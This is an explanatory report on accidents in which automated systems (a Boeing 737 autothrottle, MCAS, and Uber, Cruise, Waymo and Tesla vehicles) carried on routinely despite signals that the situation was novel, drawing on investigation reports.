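# Incidents where automated systems handled an unforeseen situation as routine

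## What counts as handling an unforeseen situation as routine

Automated systems drive cars, fly airliners and trade shares by applying responses that their designers worked out in advance. Eventually such a system meets a situation that none of those responses fits. It may stop, slow down or hand the matter to a person, or it may carry on as normal even though it already has information indicating that the situation is unusual. Investigators have traced fatal accidents and large financial losses to systems that carried on in this way. Similar incidents have begun to appear with AI agents, which are language models that perform tasks by taking actions on computer systems.

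An incident belongs to this type if it meets three conditions:

1. The situation was unforeseen, meaning that the people who designed or deployed the system had provided no suitable response to it. It need not be rare. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, yet for the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 this was an unforeseen situation.
2. The system gave its routine response: the action it takes in ordinary cases, without stopping, asking or adding caution suited to the situation.
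3. A signal of novelty was available to the system during the event. This is information that marked the situation as unlike those for which its designers had built it.

The third condition matters most because a machine cannot act on what it cannot detect. A clue that an investigator later finds in a maintenance file does not count as a signal of novelty, because the system did not have it during the incident. The conditions do not establish how strong the signal was or whether acting on it would have helped, so those questions need separate evidence in each case.

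### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

The crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 meets all three conditions, and the machinery was simple enough to trace the information from instrument to engine. The fullest account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The aircraft was flying from Istanbul with 128 passengers and seven crew when it crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine people died, including the three pilots in the cockpit.

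The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the echo of a radio signal. The left one supplied the autothrottle, the computer that moves the thrust levers to set engine power. The right one supplied the autopilot, which was steering the aircraft down towards the runway. During the approach, the left altimeter read minus 8 feet, while the right one read the correct height.

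An altimeter's computer labels each height it sends out. "Normal" means that other systems may use the value, "fail warn" means that the computer has detected a fault, and "non computed data" means that the echo is too weak. If the left altimeter's height is labelled "fail warn", the autothrottle switches to the right altimeter and a red flag appears on the captain's display. On flight 1951, the computer detected no fault and labelled a height of minus 8 feet "normal".

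Just before touchdown in an automatic landing, the autothrottle cuts the engines to idle in a mode called "retard flare". The mode starts when the radio height is below 27 feet, the wing flaps are out beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding nor moving to an altitude selected by the pilots. The false radio height reading met the height condition far too early, but the mode did not start yet because the aircraft was flying level at a selected 2,000 feet. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up so close to the runway that it was above the normal descent path, so the crew selected a steeper descent to reach the path. The aircraft was then no longer holding an altitude, and the autothrottle pulled the engines back to idle.

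Nothing looked wrong in the cockpit, because an aircraft needs idle power anyway when it has to descend and slow down at once. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2009) found that for 70 seconds the aircraft did what the crew expected. But the speed kept falling, and at about 750 feet it dropped below the 144 knots the crew had selected, while the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path. At about 460 feet the control columns began to shake, which is the 737's warning that the wings are close to losing lift. One of the pilots pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle, still in its landing mode, pulled them back. The levers reached full power nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet.

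The right altimeter gave the clearest sign that the situation was new. It showed a height close to 2,000 feet when the autothrottle cut engine thrust because the left altimeter showed minus 8, and one aircraft cannot be at both heights. The autothrottle could also have received the correct height. Dekker wrote that it always takes its height from the left altimeter, but the Dutch Safety Board, reporting ten months later, described a switch to the right one after a "fail warn" label.

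The reading of minus 8 feet was itself suspicious. Valid readings run from minus 2 to minus 6 feet when the aircraft is standing on its wheels. The Dutch Safety Board noted that a height of minus 8 feet cannot occur, but it is within the range that the altimeter's design allows. The duration of retard flare was also suspicious. It should start below 27 feet and switch off two seconds after landing, but it ran for about a minute and a half without any landing.

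The disagreement between the altimeters did have one visible effect, an amber light that came on about half a minute before the stall warning, while the crew was preparing the speed brakes (panels that rise from the wings after touchdown). The light warned only that the speed brakes might not deploy automatically. A green light, which indicates normal operation, had also come on. The crew moved the speed brake lever in and out three times and relied on the green light.

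Acting on the disagreement between the altimeters would very probably have saved the flight. From 2006 Boeing delivered new 737s with software that blocks retard flare if the two altimeters differ by more than 20 feet. On flight 1951 they differed by almost 2,000 feet, but the software did not run on the older make of autothrottle, which this aircraft and about 1,200 others had. Even the newer software might not have saved the flight, because the Dutch Safety Board found in tests that it could not prevent every false activation.

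### What the definition leaves out

An incident does not qualify if a part failed and the system had no evidence to contradict it. Suppose the aircraft had carried only one altimeter, which gave a plausible but false reading of 20 feet, and no other instrument that bore on height. The autothrottle would still have cut engine power and people might still have died, but nothing in the system's data would have marked the situation as unusual. That would be an equipment failure, and the remedy would be a better altimeter or a second one.

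Unforeseen situations are harder to separate from risks that the designers knew about and accepted. Flight 1951 is a borderline case because Boeing had foreseen the fault, in the everyday sense of the word. In June 2004 a Boeing safety review board discussed two reports of retard flare starting at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, after altimeter readings of minus 7 and minus 8. Boeing ran statistical analyses and simulator tests and concluded that there was no safety problem. As far as the Dutch Safety Board could establish, Boeing reasoned that the fault was very unlikely below 500 feet and that pilots would have enough warnings to step in.

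Boeing still had not provided a suitable response. An engineer who lets a car drive over a plastic bag has judged that driving on is right. Nobody at Boeing thought it was right to idle the engines at 2,000 feet, and the company relied on the pilots to undo it. Yet neither the manuals nor the training told pilots that a fault in the left altimeter could reach the autothrottle while the right autopilot was flying. This report therefore counts the case as unforeseen. The American team in the Dutch investigation, which included Boeing, would have disagreed. According to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in 2020, the team objected to criticism of the missing software update, arguing that nobody had identified an unacceptable risk.

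That judgement rested partly on a low fault rate, which Boeing and the regulator calculated by dividing the number of reported faults by the fleet's total flight hours. The fault can start retard flare only during an approach, which is a short part of any flight, so the Dutch Safety Board suggested that time spent in approaches might give a truer measure of the risk. Pilots also reported few of the faults. Recorded data from the accident aircraft alone contained 148 false heights in 1,143 flights.

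A correct alarm that comes too late also falls outside the definition. The shaking control columns in the same accident are an example. Dekker held that the warning came too late for this crew in this situation, while the Dutch Safety Board, relying on simulator tests, found that full power at once would have saved the aircraft. This matters for judging the crew but does not affect the classification of the accident, because the stall warning is meant to warn of dangerously low speed, and it did.

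The last exclusion is human misuse, where somebody uses a system in a way that its instructions forbid or deliberately feeds it false data. Flight 1951 still counts, because using the autothrottle on an approach was normal practice at the airline. The pilots did make mistakes. By their airline's rules they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, since they had not finished preparing the aircraft for landing, and in the last phase nobody was watching the speed. But human error often contributes to accidents in which a machine also gave a routine response to an unforeseen situation.

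### Whether a sensor fault can be an unforeseen situation

One could argue that the autothrottle at Schiphol was not in an unforeseen situation and only received a wrong sensor reading. Engineers expect sensors to fail, the fault was inside the aircraft, and the traffic, runway and weather that morning were ordinary.

Whether a sensor fault counts as an unforeseen situation depends on what the designers had provided for. They had planned for an altimeter failure that the altimeter's computer detects, in which case the autothrottle switches to the altimeter on the other side. In this incident, the computer marked the faulty reading "normal", and the older autothrottle had no response to that. A sensor fault can therefore count, but only if other information in the system contradicted the faulty reading, since otherwise every short circuit would qualify.

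The Boeing 737 MAX, a later model of the same airliner, is a good test of the rule. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. According to a description published by the Senate Commerce Committee, MCAS did this in manual flight, with the flaps retracted, once the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed a threshold. A vane on each side of the aircraft measured that angle. False readings from one vane set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the nose of the Ethiopian aircraft went down four times without a command from the crew.

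The MAX meets the condition about available information. According to Code7700, a pilot's website, each of the two flight-control computers could access the other's data but was not designed to use it. The MAX also had an alert to tell pilots when the two vanes disagreed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reported that the alert was not working on the Lion Air aircraft, and that the Indonesian investigators criticised this fault while Boeing considered the alert inessential to flying the plane. The MAX also meets the condition about the missing response. Boeing had again counted on the pilots, and its assumptions about how they would react were wrong, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*, a summary of the Indonesian findings.

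Boeing rejected the comparison with flight 1951 because, it said, the inputs and phases of flight were different. Joe Sedor of the US National Transportation Safety Board, who led the American team in the Dutch investigation and later oversaw his agency's work on the MAX, accepted that reliance on a single sensor contributed in both cases. But in the article that the NZ Herald carried, he warned against reducing such accidents to the number of inputs. That is a fair objection to the claim that the accidents had the same cause. The definition, however, requires only that contradicting data were on board and went unused, which was true of both designs.

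### Signals of novelty and how systems lose them

Signals of novelty come in several kinds:

- An interpretation that keeps changing. Software that labels an object a vehicle, then a bicycle, then a vehicle again has probably met something that fits none of its types well.
- A forecast that fails. The system acts on an expectation, and what it expects does not happen. The landing mode that ran for a minute and a half without a landing is an instance.
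- Sources that contradict each other, like the two altimeters or the two vanes.
- Abnormal output from the system itself, such as the flood of orders that faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent to the stock market in 2012.
- Explicit notices: road signs, warning tape, or a written instruction not to touch something.

Signs of an exception differ in how much designers have to anticipate. A system can detect a contradiction between two altimeters by subtracting one reading from the other, even if nobody imagined the cause. An explicit notice is much more specific, since a person put it there to mark an exception, but it is useless to a system that cannot read it or connect it with its current task.

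A system can have such a signal available and still behave as if it did not. In the simplest case, the system has the raw data, but its software never computes the signal from them. For example, the autothrottle on flight 1951 had access to both heights but never compared them.

In other systems, one step produces the signal and a later step discards it. For example, software might reclassify an object five times in four seconds but store only the latest label. Each label may be reasonable, but the software has discarded the changes, which were the informative part.

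In other cases, the signal gets through, but only to a part that cannot act on it. A small example is the amber speed-brake light, which came on because of the difference between the altimeters but had no influence on the engines. People can be in this position too. The pilots could have taken over the thrust levers at any moment, but neither the light nor their manuals gave them a reason to connect the light with engine power.

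Finally, the part of the system that makes the decision may receive the signal but give priority to another goal. For example, a car's software may detect a possible obstacle but not brake, to avoid the discomfort and danger of braking hard in traffic. These cases are the hardest to judge, because most odd readings turn out to be harmless and carrying on is usually correct.

A single incident can involve more than one of these losses, as flight 1951 did with its uncompared altimeter readings and its amber light. The distinction matters mainly when choosing a fix. A third altimeter would not have helped flight 1951 as long as the autothrottle did not compare their readings, and a better comparison helps little if its result only turns on a light.

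### How self-driving cars and driver assistance work

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task, as in a robotaxi with no driver. Its makers design it, or a regulator approves it, for set operating conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. A signal can go missing at any of several stages. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, first detect an object. Classification then assigns the object to one of a fixed list of types, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. Path prediction forecasts where the object will move next, often based on its type, since a bicycle in a traffic lane and a pedestrian at the kerb tend to move differently. Planning uses that forecast to choose the car's own path and speed. The cycle repeats many times a second, so a classification error can lead to a wrong forecast and a wrong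 plan almost at once.

Driver assistance uses much of the same technology but divides the work differently. It steers and controls speed, while a human must watch the road and remains responsible. Its designers rely on the driver to handle situations that the software cannot, much as Boeing relied on the pilot in 2004. Whether this is a suitable response depends on what the driver can see and understand, and on how many seconds the driver has to act.

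## Road users the software could not place

In Tempe in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software kept changing its classification of her and kept mispredicting her path, both signs that the situation was unfamiliar. In 2023, robotaxis hit a city bus and a towed pickup truck after their software wrongly predicted how those vehicles would move.

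### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 44 mph, driven by an automated system that Uber was developing, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

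The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data. The system reported no sensor failure, the road was dry and lit by street lamps, and nothing blocked the car's view of Herzberg. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each classification and path in the table applied until the next row.

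| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not on the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Static; not on the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not on the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
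| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not on the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path | Begins a one-second delay |
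| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | No change | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Before the alert, the car was gradually slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

### Why the forecast stayed wrong

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, explains how the software produced these forecasts:

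1. It classified each detected object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown.
2. It gave the object a goal that depended on this classification. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and neither did a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.
3. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to predict possible paths.
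4. If the classification changed, it stopped using the tracking history and made its next forecast as if the object were new.

At 4.2 seconds before impact, for example, the software reclassified Herzberg from "other" to "vehicle". This discarded her earlier positions, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, it had tracked her as a vehicle long enough to build a short history. But it assumed that vehicles follow their lanes, so it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, beside the car. Then it reclassified her and discarded her history again.

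Neither forecast required the car to brake, because an object that stands in the next lane or drives along it is not in the car's path. The danger came from her sideways movement, which the software could detect only by comparing her positions over time.

The sensors recorded Herzberg's movement throughout. She was where the left-turn lanes begin when radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, and at 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane. Neither a stationary object nor a vehicle following its lane would have moved across lanes this way. Each forecast failed, but the software did not count the failures or become more cautious.

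The treatment of "other" objects made this worse. An object was classified as "other" when it matched none of the known types, which is about as clear a sign of novelty as such software can produce. Yet the software treated these objects as stationary and as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path, so it disregarded an unidentified object in the next lane.

Accounts differ on whether the software could recognize pedestrians away from crosswalks. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that it could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's final report suggests this, but in its more detailed explanation the NTSB wrote that the software could identify such pedestrians and did not assign them a goal of crossing the road. If the software had classified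 Herzberg as a pedestrian without interruption, it could still have predicted from her speed and direction that she would cross. The missing goal therefore mattered mainly because her classification kept changing.

### The one-second delay before emergency braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that a bicycle would be fully in the car's path, and steering around it was no longer possible. The software registered an emergency only then, and it was programmed to respond by waiting.

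Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or to increase its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over.

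The NTSB found that the system alerted the operator only after the one-second delay in braking had ended, although IEEE Spectrum wrote that the alert came when the delay began.

Uber said it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development, but criticised this one in combination with the rule for braking afterwards. Once the one-second delay ended, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe.

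These rules left very little room for automatic emergency braking. They defined an emergency as a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve, and after another second at 44 mph the car was almost 20 metres closer. Braking within the limits could then be enough only if the danger had eased, for instance because the pedestrian had stepped back. Herzberg was still in the car's path, so the software selected the alert and the gradual slowdown. The NTSB could not establish whether the slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.

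### When each signal appeared and how long the car needed

A car that brakes at a constant rate needs a stopping distance equal to its speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration. The Uber car was travelling at 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second. At the software's limit of 7 m/s², it needed 19.7² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 28 metres. At 44 mph it covered that distance in 1.4 seconds, so it had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise have reached Herzberg. (The stop itself takes 2.8 seconds, because the car covers the distance more and more slowly.)

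This calculation assumes full braking from the first instant, but the software limited how abruptly braking could build up, so reaching 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds. This increases the stopping distance to about 41 metres, or 2.1 seconds of travel. The next table compares both figures with the times when the signals appeared.

| Signal | Seconds before impact | Time to spare with full braking at once | Time to spare with gradual build-up |
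|---|---|---|---|
| First change of classification | 5.2 | 3.8 s | 3.1 s |
| Second change of classification | 4.2 | 2.8 s | 2.1 s |
| Classification has alternated for about a second | 2.7 | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| First classification as a bicycle | 2.6 | 1.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Object partly in the car's lane | 1.5 | 0.1 s | 0.6 s too late |
| Software registers an emergency | 1.2 | 0.2 s too late | 0.9 s too late |

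The changing classifications and failed forecasts were the signals that came in time to stop the car. By the time the software treated Herzberg as an obstacle, it could no longer stop the car within its own braking limits. Removing the one-second delay would not have changed that, though harder braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed.

A system that responds earlier can brake more gently. When the classification began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, the car was about 72 metres from her. Stopping from 44 mph at 3 m/s², less than half the software's braking limit, takes about 65 metres. Moderate braking from that moment would have stopped or nearly stopped the car before it reached her.

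But at 3.8 seconds the evidence was still weak. The classification had changed only a few times, once when lidar replaced radar as the source. If harmless objects often change classification too, a car that slows for every change would slow constantly, and false alarms also cause problems. By 2.7 seconds the case for slowing was much stronger, because the classification had alternated for about a second and an object that was supposed to be static or following its lane had moved sideways towards the car's path.

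### The Volvo braking system and the operator

The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could brake for a pedestrian, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands.

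Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In some variations the car avoided her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

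Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed ideal sensors. The stated top speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian was 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. Better evidence comes from Thatcham Research, a British organisation, which recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car at the same speed. The Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

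In the simulation, Volvo's system began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. Much of its advantage therefore came from braking immediately and harder than Uber's limits allowed, even when braking might not prevent the collision. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had resolved the incompatibility by changing the frequency of its own radars, and it kept Volvo's braking active.

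With Volvo's system off, the only backup was the operator, who was watching a television show on her phone. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash.

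It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The car had an inward-facing camera, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

The software also gave the operator no useful warning. A tablet in the car showed the route and the car's movement, but not that the system had been unable to settle on a classification for an object ahead. The first sound came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. An earlier chime might have made her look up in time to brake.

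### What Uber knew before the crash

Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this test route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that operators trained for these encounters. The operator in the Tempe crash had completed the route 73 times.

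The operator was not an adequate safeguard, though one could argue that having one shows Uber had foreseen the situation. Boeing's reliance on pilots to undo a false landing mode was inadequate for a similar reason. Uber relied on one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, seldom checked whether that person was watching, and gave no warning when the software ran into difficulty. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

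Uber's records of earlier incidents contained little warning of the Tempe crash. They listed 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 involving test cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and a pedestrian damaged a stationary test car in two. The test car hit something in only two cases. In one, the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car. In the other, the test car struck a bent bollard that leaned out of the bicycle lane into its own lane. The bollard is the closest parallel to Tempe, since it too was somewhere the software would not normally find such an object.

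Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers about safety problems on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quoted his warning that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Fortune (2018) reported that he also called for a culture "rooted in safety". According to Smart Cities Dive, the email described an incident in which a car had driven on the sidewalk.

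Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with 37 incidents in about 18 months. The official list covers only cars in autonomous mode, while Miller blamed drivers as well as the technology, so Miller may also have counted damage during manual driving. Miller also reported that backup drivers had to take control every one to three miles, which bears more directly on Tempe. If that is right, Uber's software regularly met situations it could not handle, and the company depended on its operators far more than the short list of crashes suggests.

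### Uber's simulation with revised software

After the crash, Uber changed several of the features that had failed. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the impact of an unavoidable collision, and let braking build up four times as fast.

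At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through newer software from September 2018. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross the car's path and started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

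The result is plausible, but it comes from the developer and concerns a crash that its engineers already knew in detail. It also cannot show which of the changes mattered. Because the new software classified Herzberg correctly from far away, the simulation did not test what would happen if the classification were still unstable. Keeping the tracking history should help in that situation if the software gives it enough weight. The old software had a short history at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the real impact, and it still predicted that she would follow the left lane.

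The drawbacks of the changes are also uncertain. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### The bus whose front was hidden

The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, but software can also make a wrong forecast about an object it has identified correctly. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. Cruise called the damage to its car minor, but Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate. Another crash later that year involved a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian.

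The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise explained the error in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which describes the safety defect and its remedy to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The robotaxi's sensors detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The bus then moved into the robotaxi's lane, where its rear section completely hid the front one, and within a few seconds it slowed down. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward in traffic and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

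The rear section was in full view straight ahead, and it was slowing, which contradicted this forecast. Cruise wrote in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that the car had reacted to the predicted actions of the front section instead of the actual actions of the rear. The software derived the rear's movement from the front's, and because the front was hidden, the car had no direct measurement of it to correct the error.

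The rear of the bus was good evidence about the front, because the two halves are joined and the front cannot drive on while the rear comes to a stop. The software used this connection to predict the rear's movement from the front's but, by Cruise's account, did not correct its prediction for the front when the rear slowed. Modeling the bus as able to bend made the forecast worse, since software that treated it as one rigid object would probably have responded to the visible rear section.

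Keeping an object's history helps only if newer observations can override it. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded earlier observations too quickly, while Cruise's software kept relying on one after it was out of date.

The car would very likely have avoided the collision if it had responded to the bus's rear section slowing down. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs only about 1.4 metres to stop from 10 mph, so braking a fraction of a second earlier might have been enough. It would also have been an easy case for a human driver, since the bus behaved in a way that Cruise called "reasonable and predictable".

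Cruise argued that the error was exceptionally rare, because its cars met such buses every day and had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. But according to the recall report, the feature behind the error was introduced in a software release on 12 January 2023, so only the miles driven in the ten weeks between that release and the collision could have exposed it. Cruise also said its simulations showed that similar collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. It updated the software in all 300 affected vehicles on 25 March, two days after the collision.

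### The pickup that two robotaxis hit

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck backwards, driving straight along the centre turning lane while the pickup stuck out at an angle into the traffic lane on its right. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up from behind in that traffic lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

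According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the pickup did not trail behind the vehicle pulling it as a towed vehicle normally does, because the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned sharply to one side. Since the pickup was facing backwards, those would have been its front wheels, which steer. The pickup therefore travelled at a constant angle, partly in one lane and partly in another.

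Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks but does not give the path the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck or move off in the direction it was facing. Either forecast could have made the lane appear likely to clear.

The pickup's movement contradicted the forecast, whatever the forecast was. The word "persistent" is important because a vehicle that is briefly at an odd angle may be changing lanes, but this pickup held its angle and stayed in the robotaxi's lane. Software that compared its forecasts with the pickup's next positions would have found the same error repeatedly. Waymo's explanation suggests that assumptions about how vehicles move outweighed those observations, but it is not detailed enough to confirm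 this.

The Waymo cars were moving in the same direction as the pickup and only slightly faster, so they could have avoided it by slowing to its speed and staying behind it. They could have done this without working out why it was travelling at an angle.

Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, and pickups probably are rarely towed in this way. But the two collisions within minutes suggest that the software was likely to fail whenever a car encountered one that was. The affected software had been in use since March 2022, on a fleet that numbered 444 vehicles by the time of the recall, and the weakness may have gone unnoticed because no car had encountered a pickup towed this way before.

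The second collision also raises the question of whether the system is the individual car or the whole fleet. The second car had only its own view of the pickup, which was as misleading as the first car's. The fleet as a whole had more information, because one of its cars had just hit that pickup on a road where others were driving. Waymo does not mention any warning from the first car to the second in its accounts. Such a warning would have needed only an instruction to keep away from the tow truck, not new software for predicting paths. Waymo informed the Phoenix police of both collisions that day and began to install a correction in its fleet on 20 December.

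## Tesla Autopilot and the trailers crossing its path

The Uber, Cruise and Waymo cars all detected the road user they hit but then mispredicted its movement. In two fatal crashes in Florida, Tesla cars drove under trailers. Their software had not treated the trailers as hazards, so the cars held their speed as they would on an empty road. A lack of detections is good evidence of an empty road only if the system would have detected whatever was there. Both cars also had other information indicating that the situation was unusual.

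Both drivers were using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Its cruise control holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane. The cars also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

### Williston, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, 40, was driving a Tesla Model S east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. A truck coming the other way turned left across his side of the road. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph above the speed limit, and passed underneath it. The impact sheared off the roof and killed Brown. Police cited the truck driver for failing to give way.

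Nothing hid the truck from view, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The weather was clear, the road dry and straight, and the sun high and behind the car. The car came over a crest 1,132 feet (345 metres) before the point of impact, which gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of a separate investigation, estimated that Brown could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds.

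Seven seconds was ample warning, because at 74 mph the car was still about 230 metres away. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react could still have stopped by braking moderately, at 3 m/s². A witness driving behind the truck saw the Tesla approaching and thought it would have to slow down.

Neither Brown nor the car braked. His last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, was to raise the set speed to 74 mph. The car's data contain no sign that the system detected the truck, either as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object. In the last 95 seconds, cruise control detected no vehicle to follow.

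Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven requests to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime, but never reached the second, louder chime. The NTSB could not determine why Brown was not watching the road. It found no sign that he was using a phone or computer, although his phone and one laptop were too damaged to examine conclusively.

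### Delray Beach, March 2019

The second crash happened at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019. Jeremy Banner, 50, was driving a Tesla Model 3 south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach when a truck came out of a farm's private driveway on his right. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the truck slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and was crossing the highway at about 11 mph when the car hit its trailer at 69 mph. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and Banner died. The speed limit was 55 mph, according to the Associated Press's *Autopilot was in use before Tesla hit semitrailer* (2019).

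Banner had been using Autopilot for only about ten seconds when he crashed. According to the NTSB findings reported in Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020), he switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Tesla said he had not used Autopilot earlier in the drive.

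The car's forward-facing camera recorded the truck, according to the NTSB text that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid the crash.

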